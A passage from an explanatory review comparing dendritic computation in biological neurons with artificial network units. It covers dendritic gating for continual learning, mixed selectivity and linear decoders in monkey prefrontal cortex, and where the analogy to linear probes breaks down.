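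Safaai and colleagues found no benefit from deeper trees on clean images. When they rearranged the compartments from one level into as many as four, keeping the numbers of compartments, synapses and parameters fixed, accuracy fell slightly under shunting and more under subtraction. The complexity that Aizenbud and colleagues measured may therefore not indicate how well a neuron can learn.

Iyer, Grewal and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding Catastrophe*, give dendrites a different job. The unit's main input x arrives as usual, while its dendritic segments read a separate context vector c, such as the number of the current task. The output is

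(w·x + b) × sigmoid(the strongest segment's response to c).

This kind of unit is gated, and its gate receives a different input from the rest of the unit. After each layer of these units, the network keeps only the most active ones and sets the rest to zero, so different tasks tend to activate different units.

Iyer and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm on ten tasks at once. The dendritic network succeeded in 87.5% of attempts, compared with 76.6% for an ordinary network. On the hardest task, picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, the rates were 47.7% and 17.3%. The ordinary network had nearly 500,000 more nonzero parameters and received the same task number as part of its input. However, it also lacked the sparse weights and the rule that silences most units, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the dendrites.

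They also trained the network on a series of digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels scrambled in a different fixed way. Average accuracy across all tasks was 94.6% after ten tasks and 81.4% after a hundred. Adding a method that slows changes to weights important for earlier tasks raised these figures to 97.2% and 91.6%. Because of the context gate, a unit's response to the same main input can change with the task, so a probe trained on one task may fail on another.

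### Linear decoders in the prefrontal cortex

Neuroscientists also apply linear probes, which they usually call decoders, to recordings from many neurons. Their best-known result about nonlinear combinations comes from the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that contributes to working memory and decision-making.

*The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) analyzed recordings from monkeys that had to remember sequences of objects. Many neurons responded to mixtures of several aspects of the task. The researchers could still decode each aspect from the population after removing individual neurons' selectivity for it, so looking for one neuron per feature would have missed much of the information.

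Mixtures have to be nonlinear to let a linear decoder read new combinations such as XOR. Suppose one neuron's firing rate follows a binary variable a and another's follows b. A linear decoder can't read a XOR b from these neurons, even with a thousand more whose rates are linear mixtures such as a + 2b. Adding one neuron that responds to a AND b makes XOR readable, because a XOR b equals a + b − 2(a AND b). *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, a review, reports that purely linear mixtures are rare in recordings.

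A neuron's spikes can reflect a nonlinear mixture of inputs even if its dendrites are linear. A neuron that adds up its inputs and fires above a threshold can compute AND, and its inputs may already contain mixtures from earlier neurons. The decoder therefore shows that the combination can be read from the spikes, but not where it arose.

Such mixtures may do more than make combinations linearly readable. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues that they also protect information against noise, even without a linear decoder. To separate the two explanations, the paper examined neurons in another brain region while monkeys did a task with two independent features, where a linear readout of the features' combination would not have helped them. Finding a mixture is therefore weak evidence that the brain needed that combination.

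*Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* describes recordings from prefrontal neurons in monkeys that judged whether two numbers were the same or different, a task that resembles XOR with more than two possible values. Some neurons were mixed, responding to combinations, while others responded only to number, order or the decision. Early activity reflected many details of the numbers. The later decision signal varied along only a few directions and generalized to new pairs of numbers, so the brain seems to have discarded by then many of the combinations that could be read from a richer code.

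Decoding information from an animal's neural activity doesn't show that the animal uses that information. Rigotti and colleagues provide stronger evidence of use, because the number of independent directions in the activity fell when the monkeys made mistakes. But a lapse of attention could have caused both the mistakes and the simpler activity. To test use directly, researchers would have to change the activity, as Safaai and colleagues did in their model when they replaced the branch outputs.

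Chavlis and Poirazi also report "mixed selectivity", but they measure something different, the number of image categories that activate a unit. They find that most units in their dendritic networks respond to several categories, whereas units in ordinary networks tend to respond to one. A unit could respond to several categories by adding up their features, so this result doesn't show that dendritic structure makes more nonlinear combinations readable.

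### Where the comparison fails

A ReLU unit's output depends only on its current inputs, while a dendrite's response also depends on what happened just before. According to *Local processors*, sodium events in a branch last milliseconds, NMDA spikes 50 to 100 milliseconds, and calcium events up to hundreds of milliseconds. *Dendritic normalisation improves learning in sparsely connected artificial neural networks* adds that dendrites can amplify signals selectively according to their timing and direction. A decoder that uses only average firing rates can therefore miss information carried by the order of the inputs or the timing of the spikes.

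Signals also travel backward within a neuron. When a neuron fires, the spike spreads from the axon, the neuron's output fiber, into the dendrites, where it can combine with new input to trigger a calcium event. A decoder applied to a real branch may therefore detect the neuron's output rather than the branch's contribution to it. In the two-layer model, by contrast, a hidden unit never receives the output of the unit it feeds into.

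Learning creates a similar problem. Researchers usually train artificial networks by backpropagation, which calculates how each weight affected the error and keeps these calculations separate from the activations. A synapse has to rely mostly on nearby signals. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (2026) argues that powerful learning of this kind requires separate dendritic compartments, and describes models in which a compartment explicitly represents the error. If real neurons work this way, a feature decoded from a branch could be part of a teaching signal, which isn't a concern when probing an artificial unit's activations.

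An artificial unit can have positive weights on some later units and negative weights on others, while a biological neuron's synapses are generally either all excitatory or all inhibitory. Lauditi and colleagues impose this constraint by setting any excitatory weight to zero when learning would make it negative. A linear decoder has no such constraint, so in the formula a + b − 2·AND it can subtract the AND neuron's activity. If that neuron is excitatory, a real cell can't subtract its output directly, and an inhibitory neuron has to relay the signal. The brain may therefore need two steps for a combination that a decoder reads in one.

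A dendritic branch sends its output mainly to its own cell body, so the output only has to be readable there. This difference in wiring weakens the argument from later readers, and with it the case for linear probes on dendrites. The argument applies much better to a neuron's spikes, which can reach thousands of other cells.
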